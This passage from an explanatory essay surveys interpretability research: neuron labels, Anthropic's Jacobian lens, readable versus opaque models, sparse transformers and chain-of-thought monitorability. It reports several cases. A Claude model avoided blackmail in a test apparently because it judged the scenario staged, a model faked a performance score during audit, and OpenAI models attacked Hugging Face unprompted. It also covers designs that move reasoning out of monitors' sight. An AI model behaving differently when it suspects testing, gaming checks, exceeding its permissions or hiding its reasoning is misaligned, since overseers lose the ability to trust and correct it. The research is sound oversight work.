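Some support comes from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

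Even if every neuron has a clear label, a person may be unable to follow the whole calculation. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they measured and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per label, a person would need about 79 hours to read the labels for a single token in the largest model.

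*Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models at less than 0.01%. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons with a recognisable job, while Hilton's figure concerns how the model as a whole works, which may explain why the two are so far apart. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, though his *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against the charge that meaningful interpretability is impossible.

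Superposition may also occur in one part of a network and not another. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared memory called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that this memory needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need special methods to read the residual stream.

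### Reading and editing words inside Claude

One such method appeared in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns in the shared memory of Anthropic's Claude models that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Leaving out one rescaling step, it scores every word in the model's vocabulary with the formula

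scores = *W* × *J* × *a*.

Here *a* is the list of activities at some layer. The table *J* gives the average effect that a small change in each activity would have on the activity at the final layer, and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activity into word scores. Gurnee and colleagues calculated *J* over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects a general tendency to say a word rather than the details of one text. The reading consists of the highest-scoring words.

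Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in their reading of the model's internal activity, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" as the model responded to prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

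These tests are stronger evidence than a label that seems to fit, because the researchers changed the variable and got the result they would expect if the label were right. As a control, Gurnee and colleagues also split the pattern for each concept into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part in words made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. When they swapped that part alone, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

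The readable part is still a small share of what the model computes, at most 10% of the variance at any layer. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in a form that the edit did not reach. Removing the readable part altogether almost eliminated multi-step reasoning but left fluency and the ability to find facts in a passage roughly unchanged.

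The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a language model contained a variable like *h*, the lens would at best show related words such as "debt". The method therefore works well for finding familiar concepts in an unfamiliar system, but it reveals little about variables for which people have no concept.

Familiar concepts can still matter a great deal, including to people who rely on testing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found both a plan to shut it down and material it could use for blackmail. It never threatened anyone, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in readings of its internal variables. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good record seems to have depended partly on an internal variable that marked the scenario as staged, which testers could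 not have learned from its answers alone.

### The charge of reification

Critics doubt that such labels refer to anything real. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse interpretability researchers of *reification*, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Their essay came out in June, shortly after Pope Leo XIV called for more interpretability research in an encyclical, and before the J-lens paper and Cammarata's essay.

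Weatherby and colleagues draw their main comparison with early research on intelligence. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman gave people many different tests and used factor analysis, a method that summarises the correlations between scores in a few numbers. They took the leading number to be a real quantity, general intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that the method produces a leading number for any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. The psychologist Paul Meehl observed that in human affairs everything correlates with everything, so researchers can always find a pattern and a story to fit it. Weatherby and colleagues add that AI laboratories do not agree on what internal representations are or how to find them.

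The comparison fits sparse dictionaries well. An autoencoder produces a dictionary for any activity it receives, and the "P and Q" entry above shows how the penalty could create an entry. Cammarata similarly objects to studying a list of extracted features instead of the network's own parts. His remedy would probably not satisfy Weatherby and colleagues, because "one main job" is also the researcher's judgement.

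The comparison with Spearman's general intelligence is weaker for experiments that change a variable. Gurnee and colleagues could replace "France" with "China" and predict four different answers, whereas Spearman could not replace one person's general intelligence with another's and predict the new scores. Their result makes it very unlikely that the pattern is a mere artefact, though its label may still be too broad or too narrow. The result also doesn't justify richer descriptions. For example, if a pattern raises the score of the word "panic" and affects what the model does next, that is evidence of a variable connected with panic, but not evidence that the model feels panic.

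### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

The experiments on Claude recovered concepts that people already had. The chess program AlphaZero allows a harder test, because it learned by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its network still came to represent many human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

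AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues used both:

1. They took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with continuations that its search had rated as worse.
2. They looked for a pattern in the network's activity that scored higher along the preferred continuation. If two units had activities of 3 and 1 on the preferred line and 1 and 1 on a worse one, for example, the pattern (1, 0) would score 3 against 1. They favoured patterns that used few units.
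3. They checked that the concept was useful by showing example positions to another AI system that did not know it, and kept the concept if that system then improved faster at similar positions.
4. They checked that it was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, and kept patterns that contained information found only in AlphaZero's.
5. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, who included current and former world champions.

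To decide where to look, they passed 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activity covered at each layer. In two late layers, 19 and 23, AlphaZero's games covered more directions than the grandmasters' games. In the input positions themselves, the grandmasters' games covered more, so the difference was not simply due to AlphaZero reaching more varied positions.

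In one puzzle, White's queen and rook seem ready to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say such concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them.

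The grandmasters solved puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that all four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. This is good evidence that people can learn to use a variable that no designer anticipated. It also shows that they can learn it from examples before anyone has named it.

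Four people are too few to show how well the teaching works in general, and some of their improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. They were also exceptional players, and a plan that a world champion can learn from examples may be useless to a club player. More importantly, Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that they could not teach to another AI system. The study therefore shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but it doesn't show how many are not.

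### Whether some variables will always be unreadable

In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, Alvarado and Humphreys (2017) defend the opposing view that some of the representations machines use may be permanently unknowable to people. The obstacle would be human nature, as in Humphreys's earlier idea of essential opacity, so better tools would help only up to a point.

Physicists know a great deal about ultraviolet light even though people cannot see it, so the faint pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied need not stay opaque just because they are hard to see. A variable would be a more serious problem for this view if its shortest accurate description were too long for anyone to use. An exact account of a pattern across 10,000 units might need 10,000 numbers, and any shorter account would then get some cases wrong.

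Researchers usually publish the variables they managed to read, so the successes so far do not settle whether research can remove opacity. A better test would be to pick 1,000 variables at random, describe each one, and see how well people could use the description to predict the variable's activity on new inputs and the effect of changing it. If 600 descriptions passed at first, then 800, then 950 as methods improved, that would favour the view that opacity is ignorance. If several very different methods all stopped at about 800 and failed on the same 200, the case for permanent limits would be stronger.

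Neither result would be conclusive. A failure could always be due to poor tools, so the optimistic view is hard to refute, and its defenders should say in advance what failure would change their minds. The result would also depend on who has to understand the variable. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents wrote the descriptions and another model tested them. If only machines can use such descriptions, it is doubtful that *people* understand the variable.

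### The delay between use and understanding

Even if every variable is knowable, people may rely on a network long before anyone understands it. InceptionV1 dates from 2014. Twelve years later, Cammarata described his redesigned version of it as the first substantial network he felt he mostly understood. An explanation that takes twelve years is of little use to someone whom a lender has rejected. By then the lender will probably have trained a new model, and researchers would have to check what its variables mean.

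A model built to be readable from the start avoids this delay. For other models, a developer could try to read the variables before release. Anthropic applied the J-lens to a case from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model had edited a file to fake a better performance score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model wrote the false values. Such a check could catch some problems before release, but it would miss any variable that the lens cannot express as a word.

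## Whether readable models predict less well

A designer who builds a readable model does not have to wait for researchers to decode it, but its predictions may be worse. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, while Rudin thinks they seldom do when the columns of the data already have meanings. Mathematics settles a small part of this disagreement, and the rest depends on the type of data and on what people count as readable.

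### How a restriction affects accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat readability as a restriction on the search for a formula. They compare searching a large class of formulas with searching only those in the class that somebody has judged readable. Their results hold for any definition of "readable" that does not depend on the training data.

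The best readable formula in a class cannot fit the training data better than the best formula overall, because the best overall is chosen from all the formulas in the class, including the readable ones.

The readable formula can still do better on new data. To see why, split a formula's error on new data into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best formula in the class, which a search would find if it had unlimited data. The estimation error is the extra error that arises when limited data leads the search to choose a formula that partly fits accidents in the training records (overfitting). Restricting the class can never reduce the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error because a smaller class has fewer formulas that happen to match the accidents.

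Suppose a lender compares a flexible class of formulas with a readable one. The best flexible formula is wrong for 20% of borrowers and the best readable formula for 22%. With 1,000 records, overfitting adds 6 percentage points to the flexible formula's error and 1 point to the readable one's. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the error added by overfitting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records.

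| Training records | Flexible class | Readable class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 + 6 = 26% | 22 + 1 = 23% |
| 6,250 | 20 + 2.4 = 22.4% | 22 + 0.4 = 22.4% |
| 100,000 | 20 + 0.6 = 20.6% | 22 + 0.1 = 22.1% |

The readable class predicts better with 1,000 records and worse with 100,000. The square root comes from a standard guarantee, which limits the estimation error to roughly a constant times √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of records and *d* is the largest number of records for which the class can reproduce every possible set of labels. The actual error can be much lower than this limit.

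Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between readability and accuracy is possible, so the differing results in the literature do not contradict one another. When some readable model is nearly as good as the best model, as Rudin expects for noisy data, restricting the choice to readable models adds little approximation error, and even a small reduction in overfitting can offset that error.

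Data with little noise are less favourable to readable models. If a class of models contains a formula that is almost never wrong, its estimation error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of records rather than to the square root of that number, so a hundred times as much data can cut the error to a hundredth instead of a tenth. A flexible class may gain this advantage on a task such as reading digits, but a readable class will not if even its best formula makes many mistakes.

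Restricting models to a readable form can also make a good one harder to find. For example, anyone can follow a rule that refuses a loan if debt is high and income is low, or if a payment was late and the account is new, or if the applicant has defaulted before and has no savings. But Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that no fast method can reliably learn rules in this three-part form if RP ≠ NP, a widely held assumption in computer science.

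The same rule can be written in a longer form, as a list of triples that each take one condition from each part, such as "debt is high, or a payment was late, or the applicant has defaulted before". The lender refuses the loan if all eight triples are true. An algorithm can find a rule in this form quickly. It starts with every possible triple, up to 64,000 of them for 20 yes-or-no inputs, and crosses out any that is false for an applicant the lender should have refused. Thousands of triples may remain, which would make the rule very hard to read.

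### What counts as readable

The accuracy that designers give up for readability also depends on how they measure readability. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose finding the most accurate model at each permitted level of complexity. The "price" is the accuracy lost as the limit gets stricter. For a linear formula, the usual measure of complexity is the number of terms.

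Their example of a child's age shows what this measure can miss. With height and weight on standardised scales, the best formula is

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight.

The formula for a child's age has only two terms, height and weight, but it subtracts weight, although heavier children tend to be older. The minus sign makes sense only as a correction to the height term. The height term alone is a fair approximation, with a mean squared error of 1.13, compared with 0.25 for the whole formula. The weight term alone has an error of 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 from using neither. If "readable" means that each step should make sense as a person reads it, some very short formulas won't qualify, and requiring readability may reduce accuracy more than requiring only a short formula would.

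Counting terms also ignores whether people understand the inputs. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused the loan because "character" was too low. Volunteers rated how well they understood each column in two public data sets, one about phone customers who might switch provider and one about physical signs of smoking. From the ten most useful columns, the researchers kept the five that people understood best, and they report that classification performance stayed high. The volunteers were not the people who would use the explanations, so this is only a first test of the method.

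### Results on tabular data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of readable methods, uses a fairly broad definition of readability. It includes *k*-nearest neighbours, which bases its answer on the most similar past cases. A person can look up those cases, but when the data has hundreds of columns, it may be hard to see why they count as similar. The paper is stricter about decision trees, which it limits to six levels.

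They tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets. Nine of the methods predicted a quantity, such as a price, on 137 data sets, and seven chose between two categories on the other 79. For quantities, two methods did best:

- **Explainable boosting machines** are a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.
- **Symbolic regression** searches for a short mathematical formula.

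Plain linear models ranked near the bottom, especially where the true relationship was curved. In choosing between two categories, explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the other methods, most of which performed similarly.

Each method had its own weaknesses. Nearest neighbours did badly when there were many columns and few records. Symbolic regression ranked lower on large data sets, probably because favouring short formulas kept it from using finer patterns. Decision trees and formulas with squares and products of the inputs did worse when Billa and colleagues tested them on a range of values missing from the training data. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, but took about a hundred times as long and was slightly less accurate.

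These results help a designer choose among readable methods, but they do not show whether readable models predict less accurately than opaque ones, because the main comparison includes no opaque model. However, Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between readability and accuracy.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer did find that readable models predicted less well than opaque ones. They fitted four kinds of opaque model and two readable ones to real data. The models' average AUCs on the eight data sets with two categories were as follows.

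| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model with one curve per input | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Given 1,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy person, the opaque models would rank about 917 correctly and the additive model about 900.

Whether a difference of 17 pairs in 1,000 matters depends on the decision. Suppose one person in a group of 1,001 has a disease, and each model ranks that person where its AUC suggests. The opaque model ranks 83 healthy people above the patient, and the additive model ranks 100 above. A clinic that can examine the 90 highest-ranked people will find the patient only if it uses the opaque model. A clinic that can examine 150 will find the patient with either model, and one that can examine only 50 will miss the patient with both.

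The gap in accuracy matters more when an organisation makes millions of decisions or when each mistake has serious consequences, and less when people can read the model and correct errors that the test does not detect, such as the asthma rule.

The figure of 17 is also specific to these data sets, which include wine, spam and speech sounds as well as medical records. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a credit data set because most of its columns had only two possible values, so the result is weak evidence about lending. The opaque figure is an average, and the best opaque model for each data set probably did better. The comparison may also understate what additive models can do, because the one tested was a simple model that considered each input separately.

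Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the risk of a side effect is 10% for patients who take neither of two drugs, 10% for those who take only one, and 40% for those who take both. If the four groups are equally large, the best additive formula predicts 2.5% for neither drug, 17.5% for either drug alone and 32.5% for both, so it overstates the risk of taking one drug and understates the risk of combining them.

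A term for the pair, like those in the pneumonia model, would fix this, and a doctor could still read it as a table with four cells. But 40 inputs form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so a model with a term for each would no longer be readable. An additive model can therefore stay readable and predict nearly as well as the opaque model if a few pairs account for most of the difference in accuracy, but not if the opaque model relies on many small interactions.

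Selbæk and Hammer think their results favour opaque models with post-hoc explanations over Rudin's approach. They used SHAP, a common explanation method that divides each prediction among the inputs. They turned its output into one curve per input and added up the curves to make new predictions, which had an AUC of 0.895, nearly as good as the additive model's. They therefore argue that a designer can keep the opaque model's accuracy and still tell people almost as much as a readable model would.

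The problem with this argument is that the curves leave out interactions, which are the likely source of the opaque model's extra accuracy. In the two-drug example, they would not show that the danger comes from the combination. The explanation is therefore least informative about the cases that were the reason for choosing the opaque model. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their measure does not cover other concerns, such as whether people can contest a decision.

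### Images and concept bottleneck models

Unlike most table columns, the pixels of an image don't have names. A *concept bottleneck model* deals with this by splitting the prediction into two steps. A network first estimates variables that people have named, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak". A formula, often a simple one, then predicts the bird's species from those variables alone. If the model mistakes a gull for an albatross, a birdwatcher can check the variables and correct any that are wrong.

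Training needs photographs with labels for both the species and the named variables. A common method trains both steps together to minimise

(error in the species) + λ × (error in the named variables),

where a larger λ makes the model keep more closely to the names.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2020. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 named attributes, their model was right 80.1% of the time when they trained both steps together and 76.0% when they trained them separately, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from ten signs that doctors use, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. How much accuracy is lost seems to depend on whether the named attributes cover what matters for the prediction, and doctors had already worked out a good list for knees.

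The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says that strict bottlenecks still often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that the named concepts do not cover.

Some apparently good results have another problem, called *leakage*. Suppose the variable "hooked beak" is 0.90 for one species and 0.94 for another. Both values mean "yes" to a birdwatcher, but the second step can use the difference to tell the species apart. Training both steps together encourages this, because it reduces the error in predicting the species and barely affects the error in the named variable. "Hooked beak" then contains information unrelated to beaks, so it is partly opaque despite its readable name.

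Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the variables in such models encode information beyond what their names describe, and that the obvious remedies do not fully work. Rounding each variable to yes or no, for example, removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.94, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty about a blurred beak. Leakage may explain part of the four-point advantage that Koh and colleagues got from training both steps together, because when they trained the steps separately, the second step learned from the correct attributes and could not learn to use the extra information.

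The survey describes a more open solution, which adds a separate channel for the unnamed information and trains it to contain nothing about the named concepts. This can recover accuracy without making the names misleading, but the model is then only partly readable. If most of the useful information goes through the unnamed channel, the named variables explain very little.

### Language models with most of their weights set to zero

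One approach for language models is to simplify the connections inside the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI with small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit affects many others. Gao and colleagues trained models in which only a small share of the weights could be nonzero, as few as about one in 1,000.

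After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. A unit with few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many other units.

The models learned from Python code. To see what had become readable, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They removed units by fixing them at their average activity. The resulting parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

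One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which sets the closing mark. The model still did the task when the researchers removed everything outside the circuit, but did badly when they removed only the circuit.

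Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, for example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens would exceed it with an average of 0.2, and one would fall below it with 0.1. But two in 40 tokens would average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit before they had seen it, and their test confirmed it, which is very good evidence that they had understood the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

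At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the models easier to read but worse at predicting code. Making the models larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and prediction. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

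Even the small models were not completely readable. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explaining each one by hand took about a day. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models made sense individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

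### Language models built around named concepts

Another approach leaves most of the network alone and makes its last step readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. It works somewhat like a concept bottleneck for text.

No existing list of concepts was large enough for general language, so the company used software to generate hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts. The software then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. In the finished model, the score of each possible next word is the sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder that they don't account for. For example, "Paris" might get 2.1 from a concept for French cities,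 0.8 from one for travel and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 3.4. Users who don't want the model to write about travel can reduce that concept's contribution without retraining the model.

Readable models seem to perform only slightly worse. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew. This is a fairer test than their comparison with other companies' models, which differ in many other ways. In that comparison, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

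They also report that the concept layer became more readable as the models grew. The larger models identified concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. If capability and readability always conflicted, we would expect the larger models to be less readable.

But the concept layer contains only about 4% of the model's weights. The sum shows how much "French cities" contributed to the word "Paris", but an ordinary opaque network below the layer determines how strongly that concept is present. The small loss in predictive performance therefore comes from making only the last step readable, and isn't comparable with the loss in the sparse models, where researchers could follow a whole calculation from the input to the answer.

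The model also learned concepts that were not on the list. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including British spelling, typing errors, and a single concept for "you" across six languages. People could recognise what these concepts meant after the model had learned them. A designer can therefore start with a list of named concepts without limiting the model to it, but someone then has to work out what the additional variables mean.

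### Choosing a model for a particular task

For tabular data, a designer can measure how much accuracy a readable model loses by training an additive model and several opaque ones on the same records, provided the test set is large enough. Suppose an opaque model makes 1.7 percentage points fewer errors, and the two models disagree on 10% of cases. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 1 point (√(0.1/1,000)), so the advantage could easily be luck. With 10,000 cases, the typical shift is about 0.3 points, and the advantage is almost certainly real. If the advantage is real, the designer can look for a few pairs of inputs that explain it before giving up on a readable model.

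For images, a bottleneck's effect on accuracy may depend on whether experts can already do the task from a list of signs. Doctors can grade an arthritic knee that way, so a bottleneck may not reduce accuracy there. Radiologists, however, cannot say what in an X-ray reveals a patient's recorded race. A bottleneck limited to the signs they know would probably remove most of the information about race, which may be an advantage if the designer does not want the model to use it.

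No known method makes the whole calculation of a general-purpose language model readable at an affordable cost. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study particular behaviours of ordinary ones, such as deception. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal activity into that of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect, so the translation is imperfect even for simple behaviour.

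## Whether developers should accept less readable reasoning in language models

Current language models write out part of their reasoning in ordinary words, so people can read some of it without decoding the network. Some new designs would move more of that reasoning inside the network, where people cannot read it, to make the model cheaper or more capable. Designers of earlier networks mostly accepted opacity as a side effect of learning from data. A developer who adopts one of the new designs already has a more readable alternative, and knows before training that the model will be able to do more reasoning that people cannot read.

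### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model writes one token at a time, passing the text so far through its layers to choose each one. It can work out only so much in a single pass, so on harder problems it writes down intermediate steps and uses them as input for later passes. This text is the model's *chain of thought*. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, a model has to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7.

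A chain of thought, unlike a post-hoc explanation, is part of the calculation, since later steps depend on it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives two reasons to expect it to be informative. In a standard transformer, the result of a late layer can get back to an early layer only as written text, so a long enough line of reasoning has to appear in that text. Models also tend to use words with their usual meanings, because they learn to write by predicting human text.

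Neither reason makes the record complete. A model need not write down anything it can work out in one pass. Claude, for example, gave the number of legs on an animal that spins webs without writing "spider". The text may also omit or misdescribe something that influenced the answer.

Developers still find chains of thought useful to read. Reading them helped OpenAI catch misbehaviour in a model it was training (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without a person directing them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*).

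In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), in which they called the monitoring of written reasoning imperfect but promising. They warned that it might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), they also wanted developers to build standard tests of how much the written reasoning reveals, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

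### Running the same layers several times

*Recurrent depth*, or looping, is a design decision that affects written reasoning. A looped model runs its internal activity through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Raschka's main example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026. It has 22 blocks of layers and runs through all of them twice, which makes 44 steps with only 22 sets of weights.

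Looping saves memory, but running 22 blocks twice takes about as much calculation as running 44 different blocks once. It saves computing power only if the looped model predicts well enough to replace one that needs more calculation. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Raschka describes a much smaller estimate from a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, which compared looped and ordinary models with about the same number of weights, calculation per token and memory for earlier text. The looped models needed roughly 7–18% less computing power in training to predict text equally well. This estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of looping itself, because the study controlled for more of the other differences between the models.

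The disadvantage is that nobody can read what happens between the loops. In another study that Raschka describes, looping barely changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its results on mathematics problems with several steps. A model would otherwise write the most reasoning on these problems, so looping may replace some of that writing. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, with more computation before each token, so Kahn's claim that its only readable output is its final answer is too strong.

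### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring a model's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest run of step-by-step computation its design allows without passing through something people can read. Calculations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

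Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and replaces a negative total with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

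The total is 9. Strictly, the depth is the fewest steps in which any circuit of reasonable size could compute the same function. (Without a size limit, a gigantic table of answers would make every model look shallow.) Finding this minimum is usually impractical, so researchers count the steps in one working circuit and treat the result as an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these limits range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

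In November 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a follow-up. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17).

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. Suppose a model has 22 layers, *d* = 4,096 and *S* = 32,768. Each layer then adds 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 steps. The table compares this invented model with three variations.

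| Design | Longest unread run |
|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once per token | 22 × 80 = 1,760 |
| The same 22 layers, run twice per token | 2 × 1,760 = 3,520 |
| 44 different layers, run once per token | 44 × 80 = 3,520 |
| 22 layers, with 500 rounds of reasoning that produce no text | 500 × 1,760 = 880,000 |

If the first model writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it also does 880,000 steps, but it produces a readable token after every 1,760 steps. Looping is no worse than adding layers on this measure, but it is a concern because a developer can add loops without storing more weights.

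The two groups count steps differently. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues count 1,954 steps rather than 4,490, so a figure means little unless the counting method is given. They suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

Depth also doesn't measure how clear the written text is. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it by predicting human text or similar material, and if the developer has not since given it a different kind of job. The token still counts as readable even if later training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. They accept this because it lets a developer calculate the depth before training, when the design is still easy to change. The count can also be too high. In the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 of the counted steps come from repeatedly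 rescaling small sets of 16 numbers, which could hardly amount to hidden reasoning.

### Slow growth so far, and designs that could end it

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in models with public weights. Among those that write a chain of thought, none has a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. If the computing power used for training keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow by about 22% a year. Developers have instead got more reasoning out of models by having them write more.

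Other designs could increase depth much faster. In a method from Meta called COCONUT, the model feeds its final internal activity back in as input after each pass instead of writing a token. A thousand such passes would multiply its depth by 1,000. The *full-bandwidth transformer*, which another group proposed in August 2026, writes tokens as usual but also carries internal activity over from one token to the next. A person could read the text, but the model would no longer have to put its reasoning there. Models that store internal activity as long-term memory would have a similar problem.

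### DiffusionGemma's unusual but mostly readable design

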